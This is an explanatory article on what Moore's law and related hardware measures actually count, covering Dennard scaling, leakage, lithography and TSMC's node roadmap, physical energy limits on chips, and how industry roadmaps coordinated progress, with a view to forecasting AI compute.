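# What sustains the growth of computing hardware, and how the choice of measure affects forecasts of AI compute

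## What do Moore's law and other measures of computing hardware count?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which has been about two years since 1975. It describes a trend in manufacturing and is not a law of physics. Gordon Moore, a chemist, published the first version in 1965 while directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor. He later co-founded the chipmaker Intel. Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, coined the name "Moore's law".

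People have long applied the term "Moore's law" to other things that improved in the same decades, such as processor speed, the price of computing and the energy used per calculation. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, remarked that the term had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on semi-log paper. These quantities have not all improved at the same rate, so a forecast of the computing power available for artificial intelligence depends a good deal on which one the forecaster extrapolates.

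### Transistors, chips and bits

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wires between them. A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1.

Four transistors make a NAND gate, which takes two bits and outputs 0 only when both are 1. Designers can build a circuit for any digital calculation from enough NAND gates. Transistors also help store bits. In DRAM, the main memory of most computers, each cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor and uses one transistor to control access. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to refresh it. SRAM, the faster memory on the processor itself, uses six transistors per bit. A processor's transistor count includes both the transistors used for calculation and those used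 for memory.

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is mostly a very long list of numbers. To use one, a computer repeatedly multiplies the input by those numbers and adds up the results. To train one, it does the same with a very large set of examples and adjusts the numbers as it goes. Nearly all of this is arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, so engineers rate AI chips in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s.

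Suppose a training run needs 10^25 operations and one chip performs 10^15 operations per second. A single chip would take 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years. Ten thousand chips would take about twelve days if they were never idle. In practice, they are idle some of the time while numbers move from memory to the processor. A trillion 16-bit numbers take up two terabytes of memory. The developer also has to pay for the ten thousand chips. Speed, memory or price can each limit what a developer can do.

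### The process node

Chipmakers sell their manufacturing technology in generations called process nodes, with names such as "5 nm" (nanometres, billionths of a metre). The name used to give the length of the transistor's gate, which was about half the distance from one wire to the next. This held through the 1970s and 1980s, according to *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020) by the journalist Samuel K. Moore (not the Moore of Moore's law). Each generation cut both the gate length and the wire spacing by about 30 percent. Since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, a transistor then took up half its former area, so transistor density (the number of transistors per unit of area) doubled.

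In the mid-1990s manufacturers began to shrink the gate faster than everything else, and node names began to diverge from actual dimensions. Transistors of the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates. Intel's "22 nm" node, which introduced a new transistor shape in 2011, had 26 nm gates, and half its wire spacing was 40 nm. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* dates the complete break between names and dimensions to about that generation, and adds that "2 nm" can mean different dimensions at different manufacturers.

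The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production on its 2 nm process in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). The Belgian research institute imec puts the distance from one gate to the next in 2 nm-class chips at around 48 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. A 2020 industry roadmap had listed the same 48 nm for the "5 nm" node, so a node name is best read as a label for a chip generation rather than a measurement of the chip's features.

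### What Moore plotted in 1965

In 1965 the armed forces were the main buyers of integrated circuits, and most other customers thought them too expensive. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) tried to persuade these other customers that integrated circuits would become the cheapest way to make electronics. His argument starts from the cost of a single component (a transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor).

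Put more components on a chip, and the cost of the silicon and its package spreads over more of them. But one defect can ruin a chip, so the share of chips that work, the yield, drops as the component count rises. A simple formula captures the reasoning. If a packaged chip costs C, holds N components and works with probability Y(N), then

cost per working component = C / (N × Y(N)).

For small N nearly every chip works, and the cost falls roughly as 1/N. For large N the yield collapses and the cost shoots up. Somewhere between lies a cheapest size. Moore put it at about ten components for 1962 and 50 for 1965. Cleaner manufacturing moves the minimum towards larger chips and lower costs, and he expected it to reach about 1,000 components in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost for each. (The whole chip would then cost twice as much and hold twenty times more.)

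Moore's graph plots, by year, the number of components per circuit that gave the lowest cost per component. It begins in 1959 with one transistor (2^0 components), which was hardly an integrated circuit. An early Fairchild circuit had four transistors and six resistors, and by 1965 the count was 50 to 60. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the original line was based on five points. The count had doubled about once a year, and Moore extended the line for another decade, from about 2^6 (64) components to about 2^16 (65,536) in 1975.

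Moore's published figures are slightly inconsistent. Microprocessor Report (2004), a trade newsletter, calculated that doubling 50 components every year would give 1,600 in 1970 and 51,200 in 1975, but Moore had written 1,000 and 65,000. The discrepancy matters little. Moore said in a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, that he had extrapolated from about 60 components and that precision did not matter to his argument.

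The graph doesn't directly show the largest chip anyone could build. A manufacturer could always build a chip larger than the cheapest size by paying more for each component. Moore later explained that costs rose so steeply beyond the cheapest size that the most complex chip on sale would never be far above it. In 1975 he used that assumption to check his forecast against the most complex chips.

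### The revision of 1975

The last chip on Moore's updated graph was a 16,384-bit memory made from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which pass packets of charge along a row. He counted about 32,000 components on it, or roughly 2^15. At an anniversary event that Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed, he admitted that this was nine doublings since 1965 rather than the ten he had forecast.

In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) then broke the growth down by source. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a rise of about 65,000-fold. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these account for a factor of about 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", by which he chiefly meant that designers had reduced wasted space.

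Cleverness had contributed more than either of the other factors, but it was nearly used up. The working parts of a CCD memory lie directly against one another, so Moore estimated that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Growth would then depend on larger chips and finer lines alone, and he forecast that it would slow to a doubling about every two years "by the end of the decade". Moore's text attributes this slowdown to the end of cleverness, whereas the Computer History Museum attributes the revision to the growing share of microprocessors, which were less dense than memories, in the newer data.

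Moore predicted that the slowdown would come later than it did. By his 1995 account, he placed it later because he knew that Intel had larger CCD memories in development, which would have kept the old pace going for a while. Those chips never reached the market because radiation from the packaging material corrupted the bits they held. The slope changed at once, as his calculation had implied it should.

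### Where the 18 months came from

Many people quote Moore's law with a doubling time of 18 months, but Moore said in the 1997 interview, "I never said 18 months." The figure came from Intel's marketing. David House, a former Intel manager, explained at the 2005 event that a doubling of transistors every two years was of little use in selling microprocessors, so Intel promoted their performance, which doubled about every 18 months. Performance grew faster than the transistor count because transistors also switched faster as they shrank (an effect of Dennard scaling, which the next section explains). Customers mistook the 18 months for the doubling time of the transistor count. A year before House spoke, Microprocessor Report had explained the figure as a compromise between 12 and 24 months, but House's account is firsthand.

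The three claims are about different quantities. In 1965, Moore forecast the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. In 1975, he forecast the number on the most complex chip for sale. House's claim was about how fast a microprocessor runs, which does not necessarily increase when the number of transistors doubles.

Sources still mix transistor density with the number of transistors per chip. Tom's Hardware defines Moore's law by the number of transistors on a chip "of a certain size", which is density, and gives a doubling time of 18 to 24 months. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) introduces a chart of transistors per chip as a chart of transistor density. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling of the count per chip every two years "with minimal rise in cost", a phrase that is all that remains of the 1965 argument about cost.

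Such slips do little damage over a few years but ruin a forecast over decades. Microprocessor Report projected each version of Moore's law from 50 components in 1965 to 2004. Doubling every 12 months gave 27.4 trillion, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 24 months 37 million. The newsletter judged the last figure about right, though Intel's Pentium M, a laptop processor, had 170 million transistors. That calculation also applies the two-year rate to 1965–1975, when the count doubled nearly every year. Starting from the 32,000 components of 1975 and doubling every two years gives about 740 million for 2004. Intel's newest Itanium 2 at the time, a large and expensive server processor, had 592 million.

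### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows by a fraction r each year is (1 + r)^t times as large after t years. Setting that equal to 2 gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

A quantity that grows at a rate r per year doubles in T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years. At 41 percent a year, r is 0.41 and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.344, or 2.0 years. The formula r = 2^(1/T) − 1 converts a doubling time back to a growth rate. Researchers also state growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is log10(1 + r). At 41 percent a year this is 0.15, so a tenfold rise takes a little under seven years.

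| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 0.30 | 1,024-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | 0.20 | about 100-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 0.15 | 32-fold |
| 3 years | 26% | 0.10 | about 10-fold |

Percentage growth rates can mislead because halving the rate does not exactly double the doubling time. Cutting annual growth from 41 to 20.5 percent lengthens the doubling time from two years to 3.7, not four. Logarithms are easier to work with because when quantities multiply, their logarithms add. For the same reason, steady growth makes a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic axis, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor.

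In Moore's 1975 figures, chip complexity grew 640-fold over 16 years, excluding gains from cleverer design. That is 9.3 doublings, or one about every 21 months. Moore rounded this up to two years. In 2005 he said the actual pace since his 1975 revision had been "closer to every 21 months".

### Five families of measure

The measures in common use fall into five groups.

| Family | What it counts | Usual unit | What it leaves out |
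|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Transistor count, transistor density | Transistors per chip, millions per square millimetre | How fast the transistors switch |
| Speed | Arithmetic operations per second | FLOP/s, for a stated number format (how many bits each number uses) | Price, power, time spent waiting for data |
| Price | Speed per dollar (price-performance) | FLOP/s per dollar | Electricity and other running costs |
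| Energy | Operations per unit of energy | FLOP/s per watt, which equals operations per joule | Purchase price |
| Memory | Capacity, and the rate at which data moves (memory bandwidth) | Bytes, bytes per second | Speed of the arithmetic |

Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, told Samuel Moore that no single number was enough even to judge a manufacturing process on its own, since customers care about performance, power and cost as well as area.

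The families of measures are linked, but they can grow at different rates. If a line of chips doubles in speed every two years while the price of each new chip rises by 10 percent a year, speed per dollar grows by a factor of 1.41 / 1.10, or 1.28, each year and doubles only every 2.8 years. After a decade, the chips would be 32 times as fast, but a fixed budget would buy only 12 times as much computing.

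## Why could transistors keep shrinking?

Chipmakers doubled transistor density about 25 times in the fifty years after 1970. By comparison, just six doublings would take a car from 25 miles per gallon to 1,600, and no engineer knows how to achieve that.

In *Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2012) argues that transistors could keep shrinking because a digital signal only has to represent yes or no, which does not depend on how much matter carries it. Cars and batteries can't shrink in the same way, because a car has to carry people and a battery has to deliver a certain amount of energy. Brooks compares the signal to a pile of sand that is either red or green. Half of a red pile is still red, so the pile can be halved repeatedly without changing the answer. If the halvings happen at a steady rate, the pile shrinks exponentially.

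Brooks attached three caveats. First, Moore himself had doubted in 1965 that his forecast would hold for linear (analogue) circuits, because some of their parts have to store energy in a volume. Second, a pile can't be halved once it is down to a single grain, so engineers must then find another physical property to represent the bit, which Brooks thinks they have done repeatedly. Third, the argument explains why repeated doubling is possible in this field, but not how fast it happens. A doubling every five years would fit the argument as well as one every two.

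In practice, shrinking becomes difficult well before components reach the smallest possible size, because heat constantly disturbs small electrical signals and each bit has to be read correctly every time. DRAM ran into this problem early. Its capacitors have to hold enough charge for the computer to read the bit reliably, so manufacturers have built them taller and thinner instead of simply smaller.

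### Many identical parts

Smaller components help only if a machine can use more of them. A chip consists of a few kinds of simple component repeated billions of times, so a manufacturer that learns to make one transistor smaller can shrink nearly all of them. Carmakers, by contrast, have to improve thousands of different parts, each in its own way. Computer buyers also want more calculation, and twice as many components can perform twice as many steps in the same time, as long as all of them are in use.

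No single technology sustains this growth forever. Progress usually follows an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then flattening as the easy gains run out. Computing kept growing because the industry switched to a new technology whenever an old one stalled, moving from relays to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors, then to integrated circuits. This account is right as history but weaker as a forecast, because past switches don't guarantee that the next technology will be ready in time or improve the same things. For example, the industry's switch in the mid-2000s kept transistor counts rising but did not restore the old growth in clock speed.

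### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues worked out what else has to change when a transistor shrinks. Their rule, Dennard scaling, keeps power per unit of area constant. One generation of shrinking works as follows.

Multiplying every length in a transistor by 0.7 cuts its area to 0.49 of what it was. The insulating layer under the gate also shrinks to 0.7 of its thickness. If the voltage stayed the same, the electric field across that layer (voltage divided by thickness) would rise and eventually destroy the layer. Designers therefore multiply the voltage by 0.7 too, which keeps the field constant.

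The gate works as a capacitor, and its capacitance is proportional to area divided by thickness, which gives 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7. The charge needed to switch it is capacitance times voltage, or 0.49. The current that supplies this charge falls to 0.7, so switching takes 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7 of the former time. The clock, which sets the pace of the whole chip, can tick 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to capacitance (C), the square of voltage (V) and frequency (f):

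power = C × V² × f = 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49.

Each transistor now uses half the power and takes up half the area. A manufacturer can therefore put twice as many on the same piece of silicon and run them 43 percent faster without changing how the chip is cooled. This allows 2.9 times as many switching events per second. With a new generation every two years, the switching rate of the whole chip doubles every 1.3 years. House's doubling time of 18 months for microprocessor performance falls between that and the two years for the transistor count.

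Clock speeds rose faster than the rule predicts. The IBM PC of 1981 ran at about 5 megahertz, and processors reached about 2 gigahertz in 2000, a 400-fold increase. A 1.43-fold increase per generation, over nine or ten generations, gives only about 30-fold. Designers got much of the rest by dividing the work into shorter steps, so that less had to be done in each clock cycle. For years manufacturers also kept the voltage at about 5 volts, although the rule required lowering it. The higher voltage made transistors switch faster but increased the heat per unit of area.

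### Leakage and the end of rising clock speeds

A transistor that is off still passes a little current. The amount depends on the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on. Below the threshold, in an ordinary transistor at room temperature, each tenfold drop in current requires lowering the gate voltage by at least 60 millivolts. Temperature sets this minimum, and shrinking the transistor does not reduce it.

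Suppose the threshold is 0.4 volts. Dennard scaling multiplies it by 0.7, which lowers it by 120 millivolts, and the leakage current rises a hundredfold. If the designer leaves the threshold alone and lowers only the supply voltage, the transistor has less voltage to drive it and switches slowly. Meanwhile the insulator under the gate had become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite estimates that leakage was about 0.01 percent as large as switching power at the 1-micrometre node and roughly 10 percent at 100 nm. (CMOS is the type of circuit in nearly all processors.)

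By the mid-2000s, designers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion to transistor size. The table shows how a chip then changes in one generation, with every length still multiplied by 0.7. Each figure is a ratio to the previous generation's value.

| | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, clock still rising | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
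| Clock frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Power per unit of area | 1.00 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

Transistor density rises equally in all three cases because it requires only smaller features. If clock speed rises while voltage stays fixed, the heat from each square millimetre doubles in one generation. Intel cancelled two processor designs, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 when it reached this limit. Clock speeds levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz, and even fast processors have since stayed between about 4 and 6 gigahertz.

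Keeping the clock speed fixed does not fully solve the problem, because power per unit of area still rises 43 percent per generation. After four generations with the same cooling, only about a quarter of the transistors could switch as often as before. The part of a chip that has to stay off at any moment is called dark silicon. In 2011, researchers projected that dark silicon might make up 50 to 80 percent of a chip at the 8 nm node, depending on the design, the cooling and the workload.

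Less of the area is wasted than the name suggests. In normal operation, only about a tenth of a processor's transistors switch on each clock tick anyway, and designers have filled much of the extra area with memory, which switches rarely, and with circuits that run at different times. The voltage has also fallen slowly since then. Ho and colleagues put it at roughly 0.7 volts today and cite an industry projection of 0.6, whereas a single step of Dennard scaling would take it from 0.7 to 0.49.

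### What replaced Dennard scaling

Six developments have carried most of the growth since then, and they raise different quantities.

| Development | Transistor density | Speed | Package size |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cores | No | Yes, for work that divides into parts | No |
| Specialised circuits | No | Yes, for one type of work | No |
| New transistor shapes | Yes | Modestly, within the same power | No |
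| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Yes | Little by itself | No |
| Several dies in one package | No | Yes, per package | Yes |
| Stacking | Only per unit of footprint | Yes, through shorter connections | Taller |

A core is a complete processor that can run its own program. When clock speeds stalled, manufacturers began to put two cores on a chip, and later dozens. How much this helps depends on the program. If a fraction p of the work has to run in sequence, n cores speed up a fixed job by a factor of

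1 / (p + (1 − p) / n).

If the sequential share p is 10 percent, eight cores are 4.7 times as fast as one, and adding more cores can never make the job more than ten times as fast. The formula underestimates the gain when larger machines are given more data to process. If the sequential part takes the same time regardless of the amount of data, eight cores can do 7.3 times the work in the time one core took for the original job. Neural networks are well suited to parallel computing because many of their multiplications do not depend on one another. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI work, therefore have thousands of small arithmetic units.

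Specialised circuits bring further gains. When many arithmetic units share the same control logic, each operation needs fewer transistors and less energy, though the chip becomes less useful for other tasks. Ho and colleagues estimate how much room for improvement is left using Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022. It has 80 billion transistors, a 1.83-gigahertz clock and a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (FP16). That is 148,000 transistors for each operation completed per clock cycle, whereas a 16-bit multiplier alone might need about 4,800. Even if FP16 arithmetic accounts for only a third of the chip, the overhead is about tenfold. Some of that overhead is memory and control logic the chip needs, so designers probably have less than a tenfold gain left from specialisation.

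New transistor shapes reduced leakage. In older, flat transistors, the gate lies on top of the channel that carries the current and controls it from one side. Intel adopted the FinFET at its 22 nm node. Its channel stands up like a fin, with the gate around three sides. The gate can then shut off the current more completely, which lets manufacturers shorten the channel further. Ho and colleagues estimate that 80 billion flat transistors, each leaking 10 nanoamperes at 0.65 volts, would dissipate 520 watts when idle, compared with about 0.01 watts for the same chip with FinFETs. Forecasters in the early 2000s had wrongly expected leakage to account for most of a processor's power by the end of that decade. The newest chips use nanosheets, which are thin horizontal channels with the gate on all four sides.

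Lithography determines how small a manufacturer can draw these shapes. A machine projects light through a patterned mask onto the silicon, and the finest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) follows from

half-pitch = k × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process. With k at 0.3, older machines, which use 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, print a half-pitch of 43 nm in one exposure. At the same k, extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5 nm light, print a half-pitch of 12 nm with an aperture of 0.33. Newer High-NA EUV machines have an aperture of 0.55, which reduces the half-pitch to 7 nm. Before EUV, manufacturers drew finer lines by spreading one pattern over several exposures, which took more steps and left more room for error.

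The same machines limit the size of a die, the piece of silicon cut from a wafer. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, and the H100's die is close to that limit at 814 square millimetres. To go beyond it, designers connect several dies in one package. Smaller dies also have a better yield because each is less likely to contain a defect, the same effect that lies behind Moore's 1965 cost curve. With 0.1 random defects per square centimetre, 45 percent of dies measuring 8 square centimetres work, compared with 67 percent of those measuring 4 square centimetres.

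TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said on the company's October 2026 earnings call that it was producing packages five times the maximum exposure area and developing versions of nine and 14 times (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript). Fourteen times that area is about 12,000 square millimetres, although memory takes up part of it. A package can therefore hold many more transistors without any increase in density.

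Stacking adds transistors in the third dimension. Flash storage chips already have more than a hundred layers of memory cells, and AI chips sit beside stacks of DRAM. Logic is harder to stack because it produces more heat, which has to escape through the other layers.

### Leading-edge manufacturing in late 2026

TSMC, which makes Nvidia's AI chips, has had its 2 nm node (N2) in mass production for about a year. N2 accounted for 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3 percent in the second. The 3 nm and 5 nm nodes accounted for 33 and 28 percent, so a forecaster who assumes chips use the newest node as soon as it enters production will be early by a year or more.

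Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that TSMC's next full step, the A14 node, will start trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) covers the roadmap that TSMC presented in Munich in November. It adds figures for A16, which combines N2P (an improved N2) with a new way of supplying power, and for N2U, the last planned refinement of the 2 nm family.

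| Node | Volume production | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | Starts around the end of 2026 | N2P | Up to 10% higher | Up to 20% lower | Not given |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P | About 4% higher | About 10% lower | Not given |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | Nearly 20% higher |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | Not given | Not given | Die 6% smaller |

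Under Dennard scaling, each generation doubled density and raised speed by 43 percent with no increase in power per unit of area. At the same clock speed, power per transistor fell by 66 percent. TSMC's A14 process offers 20 percent more density, and customers have to choose between higher speed and lower power. TSMC calls this a full-node stride, but it would take about four such steps to double density, which a single generation did in the 1990s.

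A16 moves the wires that supply power to the back of the wafer, which leaves the front free for signals. Earlier guidance in Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) had scheduled A16 for the second half of 2026, so it is roughly on time. The design takes extra work and is useful mainly in large chips that use a lot of power. According to IT之家, Nvidia is reportedly the first customer, for its Feynman generation of GPUs, and the first A16 chips will appear about a year after production begins. A13 is an optical shrink of A14, with lengths reduced to 97 percent of the original. TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* describes its design rules as fully compatible with A14, so customers can move existing designs to it cheaply. A12, also due in 2029, adds back-side power delivery to A14. TSMC puts its energy efficiency at 2.3 times that of N3P, a 3 nm process.

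None of these nodes depends on High-NA EUV. In June 2026, a shareholder asked whether TSMC risked repeating Intel's mistakes by not buying the machines. Wei replied that TSMC had bought them but was not using them in production because of their cost, according to 中央社's *魏哲家：台積有買High-NA EUV 暫未量產因成本高* (2026). TSMC now plans to use them from 2030, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* names A10 or A11 as the likely first node.

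With today's 6-inch masks, High-NA machines expose only half the usual area at a time, so an AI chip the size of the H100 would not fit in one exposure. TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines, want to move to 12-inch masks. They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and to be fully ready by 2033, according to Huang (2026), in *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers on the clock*.

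Wei also said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the factories and reach full output. Any node that will be in mass production by 2031 is therefore already in development, so transistor density over the next five years is easier to forecast than most things about AI, though delays are still hard to predict.

### The physical limits ahead

Transistors can only get so small, but the industry's plans stop well short of that limit. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 industry roadmap in which the distance from one gate to the next falls only from 48 nm to 38 nm by 2037. Estimates of the shortest physically possible gate run from about 3 nm down to 0.5 nm, the width of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal. A transistor is typically about five times as wide as its gate is long, so its width might shrink to between 15 and 2.5 nm. Chips also pack transistors less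 densely than their node allows. The H100 averages one transistor per 10,175 square nanometres, a square about 100 nm on a side.

Energy is the tighter limit. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat, a minimum that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Protecting a bit from random thermal disturbance takes perhaps ten to a hundred times more energy. Ho and colleagues used a range of 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules per switch. They then estimated the number of switches in the simplest useful operation, multiplying two 4-bit numbers. A minimal circuit has about 300 transistors, and a tenth of them switch on a given clock tick, so the minimum is 30 switches. Their upper estimate is 3,000, to allow for control logic and other overheads.

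Transistors also have to charge the wires between them, which costs

energy = capacitance per unit of length × wire length × number of wires × V².

Wire capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022, so most energy savings have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages. In theory a transistor can operate at 36 millivolts. At that voltage, however, its current when on is only about four times its current when off, which makes the two states hard to distinguish. The circuit would need so much error correction that the energy saving would probably disappear. Ho and colleagues allowed for 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

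They drew values at random from all these ranges and calculated the most operations that a CMOS processor could perform per joule. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 at 4 bits, which they converted to 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12, so the ceiling is about 207 times higher. One standard deviation either way is a factor of five, which gives a range from about 40 to 1,000 times.

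A factor of 207 is 7.7 doublings. Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of GPUs, measured on 32-bit numbers, doubled about every 2.7 years over the preceding 15 years. If that pace continued from the H100, chips would reach the central estimate in about 21 years, in the early to mid-2040s. The range of one standard deviation runs from the late 2030s to about 2050. The true ceiling may well be lower, because the estimate mainly counts the short wires inside the arithmetic units. By the paper's figures, reading one 16-bit number from DRAM takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of the operation that uses it.

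A limit on chips' energy efficiency eventually limits how far the cost of computing can fall. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If chips of the same efficiency became free, the cost of a calculation would fall only elevenfold, and the remaining cost would all be electricity.

There is good reason to think chips could hold more transistors. The industry's roadmap for 1999 listed obstacles with "no known solutions" on the way to 100 nm features, yet density rose about 300-fold over the next two decades. Manufacturers have also barely begun to stack layers of logic transistors. A billion transistors per square millimetre would be about ten times the H100's average density. If manufacturers reached that density and stacked 100 such layers, each 40 micrometres thick, on a die 30 millimetres square, the block would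 be 4 millimetres tall and hold 90 trillion transistors, over a thousand times as many as the H100. Each transistor would still take up a volume containing about two billion atoms, while DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms.

At the H100's average power per transistor, however, that block would dissipate about 790 kilowatts. Even if a 207-fold improvement in efficiency went entirely into lowering power per transistor, the block would still dissipate nearly 4 kilowatts. Slower clocks would reduce the power further, partly by allowing lower voltages, but the buyer would need more chips for the same speed.

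Other ways of avoiding the limit require a different kind of machine. Ho and colleagues exclude analogue computing, optical connections, designs that calculate inside the memory, and reversible logic, which recovers most of the energy of each switch instead of releasing it as heat. Reversible logic would not be subject to Landauer's minimum, but designers would have to rework their circuits substantially to use it.

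## Did chipmakers make Moore's law true by planning for it?

Physics allowed transistors to keep shrinking, but it did not set the two-year schedule. A common explanation is that Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a forecast that comes true because people believe it and act on it. Moore himself came to accept this. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, quotes him as saying that the law "sort of drives itself" because companies that leave the curve fall behind.

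If firms keep up the pace of Moore's law because each expects the others to, the trend could end when their plans change, long before transistors reach a physical limit.

### How a shared date coordinates the industry

Early chipmakers built much of their own equipment. Moore recalled a Fairchild technician who made parts for a bonding process at home on nights and weekends, then left to found one of the first equipment companies when the sideline grew. As circuits became more complex, outside suppliers took over most of this work. A new chip generation now needs lithography machines that print finer lines, light-sensitive chemicals (resists) that suit those machines, software for designing with the new transistors, and customers with designs ready to manufacture.

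In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody says that a change to one manufacturing step affects the steps before and after it, so firms have to plan changes years ahead. But they don't tell one another everything, so they need a target that each can work towards without knowing exactly what the others are doing.

A factory can't start production until the last piece is ready. Suppose a resist maker can finish its product in two years for $100 million or in three years for $70 million. If it expects the machines to take three years, finishing early costs an extra $30 million and brings in no sales for a year. If it expects the machines in two years, finishing late lets a rival's resist into the factories. So it does best to finish when it expects the other suppliers to finish. They reason the same way, so if all of them expect the same date, they tend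 to be ready by then.

This reasoning explains why the industry would keep to a regular schedule once it had one, but not why the schedule was two years rather than three. It also assumes that somebody can meet the date at an acceptable cost. The lithography specialist Chris Mack notes in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that the industry had expected EUV machines as early as 2004 and was still waiting for them in 2015. In the meantime, manufacturers had to use multiple exposures.

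Competition can also produce a steady pace, even if nobody believes in Moore's law. Until the late 1970s, a few American firms could delay a generation of memory chips because hardly anyone else could supply them in volume. Then Japanese manufacturers entered the market, helped by a joint research programme that their government partly funded from 1976 to 1979. For the 64-kilobit DRAM, most American firms were delayed by new techniques they had adopted partly to prepare for the 256-kilobit generation. The Japanese firms upgraded their 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier.

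Costs fell quickly as production grew, so the latecomers had to match falling prices while their own costs were still high. By 1983 Japanese firms had three-quarters of the world DRAM market. The American firms had lost by trying to get ahead of the usual pace, but a firm that worked slowly would have lost as well.

### The industry roadmaps

From 1992 the industry wrote down its expected dates. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, published a national roadmap in 1994 looking ahead to 2010. A central assumption of the roadmap was that Moore's law would continue, as Schaller points out. An international edition followed, with sponsors in Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. According to Mody, it set benchmarks for almost every aspect of manufacturing, which any firm, agency or university could work towards.

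The roadmap also gave separate dates for different stages in a chip's life. For the one-gigabit DRAM, it dated the first demonstration to 1997 and the first engineering samples to 1999, and it forecast volume production for 2003. A supplier needs to know which stage a forecast refers to, since the first and last of these dates are six years apart.

In July 2016, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016) announced the end of the international roadmap, citing changing research needs. For the roadmap's last edition, the organisers had already replaced 17 working groups with seven teams, only one of which, "More Moore", was named for the old goal. Fudzilla's *Transistors will stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported the edition's forecast that shrinking the transistors in microprocessors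 would no longer be economical after 2021, and that manufacturers would raise density by other means. The forecast was at least partly right, since gates are about as far apart in 2 nm chips as in 5 nm chips, while density has continued to rise.

The engineering society IEEE had announced a successor, led by the engineer Paolo Gargini, on 4 May 2016, according to Semiconductor Digest. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2020 Edition* (2020) describes the roadmap as a continuation of the earlier ones and adds data centres, communications and quantum computing to its scope. IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* lists editions up to a 2025 update.

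### The case for a self-fulfilling prophecy

Carver Mead, who named Moore's law, thought it was about belief. Schaller quotes him saying that Moore "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going". Mead and others then calculated how far transistors could shrink, and their results persuaded more people that the trend could continue. On this account, belief came first, but calculations still had to show that the trend was technically possible.

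Schaller adds a second loop, through software. Programmers expect more memory and faster processors, so they write larger programs. Customers then need new computers to run the programs, so chipmakers can count on buyers for the next generation of chips. Schaller cites Nathan Myhrvold, then at Microsoft, who counted the lines of code in the company's products and concluded that software had grown faster than Moore's law.

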